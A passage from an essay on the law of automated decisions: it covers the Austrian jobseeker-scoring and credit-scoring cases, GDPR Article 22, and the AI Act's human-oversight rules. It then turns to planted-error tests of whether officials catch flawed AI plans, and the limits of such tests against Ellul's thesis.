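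Two weeks later, in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), Austria's highest administrative court ruled in a case about a program built by the public employment service. The program estimated each jobseeker's chances of finding work from data such as age, sex, education, health and previous career, and sorted people into groups with high, medium and low chances. It took no account of motivation, debts or housing. Counsellors were to discuss the result with the jobseeker and then decide for themselves. The data protection authority banned the program from January 2021 unless the service found a proper legal basis for it, partly because counsellors might base some decisions on the program alone.

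A lower court had lifted the ban, reasoning that the decision wasn't automated because counsellors had the last word and the service had given them guidelines and training. The authority objected that short appointments would lead counsellors to adopt the figure routinely, but the court treated that as a separate matter of whether the service followed its own rules. The higher court annulled this judgment. *Automated Administrative Decisions* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025) discusses the case together with SCHUFA. The lower court had relied on the counsellors' right to decide, while the authority doubted that they would exercise it. Since the service hadn't yet made the program compulsory, a trial with planted errors could have tested whether counsellors corrected the figure or simply adopted it.

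In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not suffice. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A planner faces the same kind of question in a goal-change test.

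Regulators have begun to apply these rulings. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, in September 2025 the Austrian authority forbade the credit agency KSV1870 to score a complainant for use in automated decisions without that person's consent. This was an easier case than SCHUFA. The customer had applied online to an energy supplier, and according to noyb, the privacy group behind the complaint, the refusal was fully automated too, so no person had ratified the score.

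The law may still change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, including Article 22. A compromise text among the member states seemed to drop the changes to that article, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed on their position in October 2026, but the European Parliament still had to settle its own, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

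None of this would help a citizen who suspects that a minister ratified an AI's energy plan, because Article 22 protects individuals against decisions about themselves. But the Court's method of identifying where a decision was made could also work for governments. A parliament could require whoever prepares a plan to explain it whenever the minister draws strongly on it.

### The stop button

The AI Act addresses the problem by regulating the overseer's tools. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and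 Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming that bias in a statute.

When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration and border control where they consider it disproportionate. Separation is important because the second check adds much less if the second person knows what the first one said.

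These are mostly conditions for control, and people can meet all of them without exercising control. The reviewer who approves 950 plans at random may understand the system, know about automation bias and have a stop button on her desk. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible checks, from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether oversight works. Finding out whether anyone would press the stop button requires something like a planted-error test, because a checklist can only confirm that the button exists.

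There is time to design such trials. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for one group and August 2028 for another, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The duties apply to uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medicine. They probably wouldn't apply to an assistant that drafts a national budget, although its mistakes would affect more people.

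### Limits of the tests

A finance minister can't choose a goal as freely as an experimenter can assign one by tossing a coin. If investors or rival states punish every aim except growth, even a planner who would follow any instruction perfectly might receive the same one each time. This also limits mutual information, because a plan can't reveal more about the goal than there was to know. If 95 ministers in 100 would choose growth, the goal carries only 0.29 bits, so the adopted plans can't reveal more than that. An experiment with evenly split goals would yield 1 bit and wouldn't detect the pressure on ministers.

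Ellul could therefore accept a perfect result in the laboratory and still say that competition had already settled the matter. To answer him, an investigator would have to test whether organisations' goals differ less under strong competition than under weak competition. This may well be true of banks. Governments have more room to set their own goals, judging by how differently rich countries tax and spend.

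Rare decisions are also hard to test. A government builds a project like Pierrelatte only once, and nobody should plant a false plan during a war. Even in calmer times, a minister may see too few plans for a reliable score. If she approves all four planted plans in a year, she may still normally catch half of them, since someone who does would miss all four one time in sixteen. Testing her on smaller decisions doesn't solve this, because she may read a plan for a reactor far more carefully than one for office furniture.

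A government that keeps an AI planner's model and documents can rerun it many times with other goals, which would show how far its drafts depended on what the minister asked for. Nobody could have tested the French engineers of 1955 this way. To judge the minister's own part, investigators would still need minutes, notes and a record of her goals. They would also have to choose the right date, since an audit of Britain's options on 23 March 2020 would have found almost none, and one in February would have found several.

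Ellul's "higher necessities" are harder to test. If the plan changes with the goal, he can say that necessity produced the goal. If an audit finds five missing plans, he can say that all five would have failed. His opponents can also explain away results that count against them. They can say that a score of 0 bits only shows that everyone wanted the same thing, or that a minister who approved planted errors was delegating sensibly.

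The remedy is for both sides to agree beforehand on what gap or how many bits would count against them. Anyone who believes in a necessity would also have to say which option it requires before the minister chooses. Ellul sometimes made such forecasts. He was wrong about de Gaulle's constitution and, by his own later account, right about Castro. Two forecasts are far too few to judge a theory, but a few hundred, written down in advance and covering ordinary decisions as well as famous ones, would fairly test his claim about what happens "most often".
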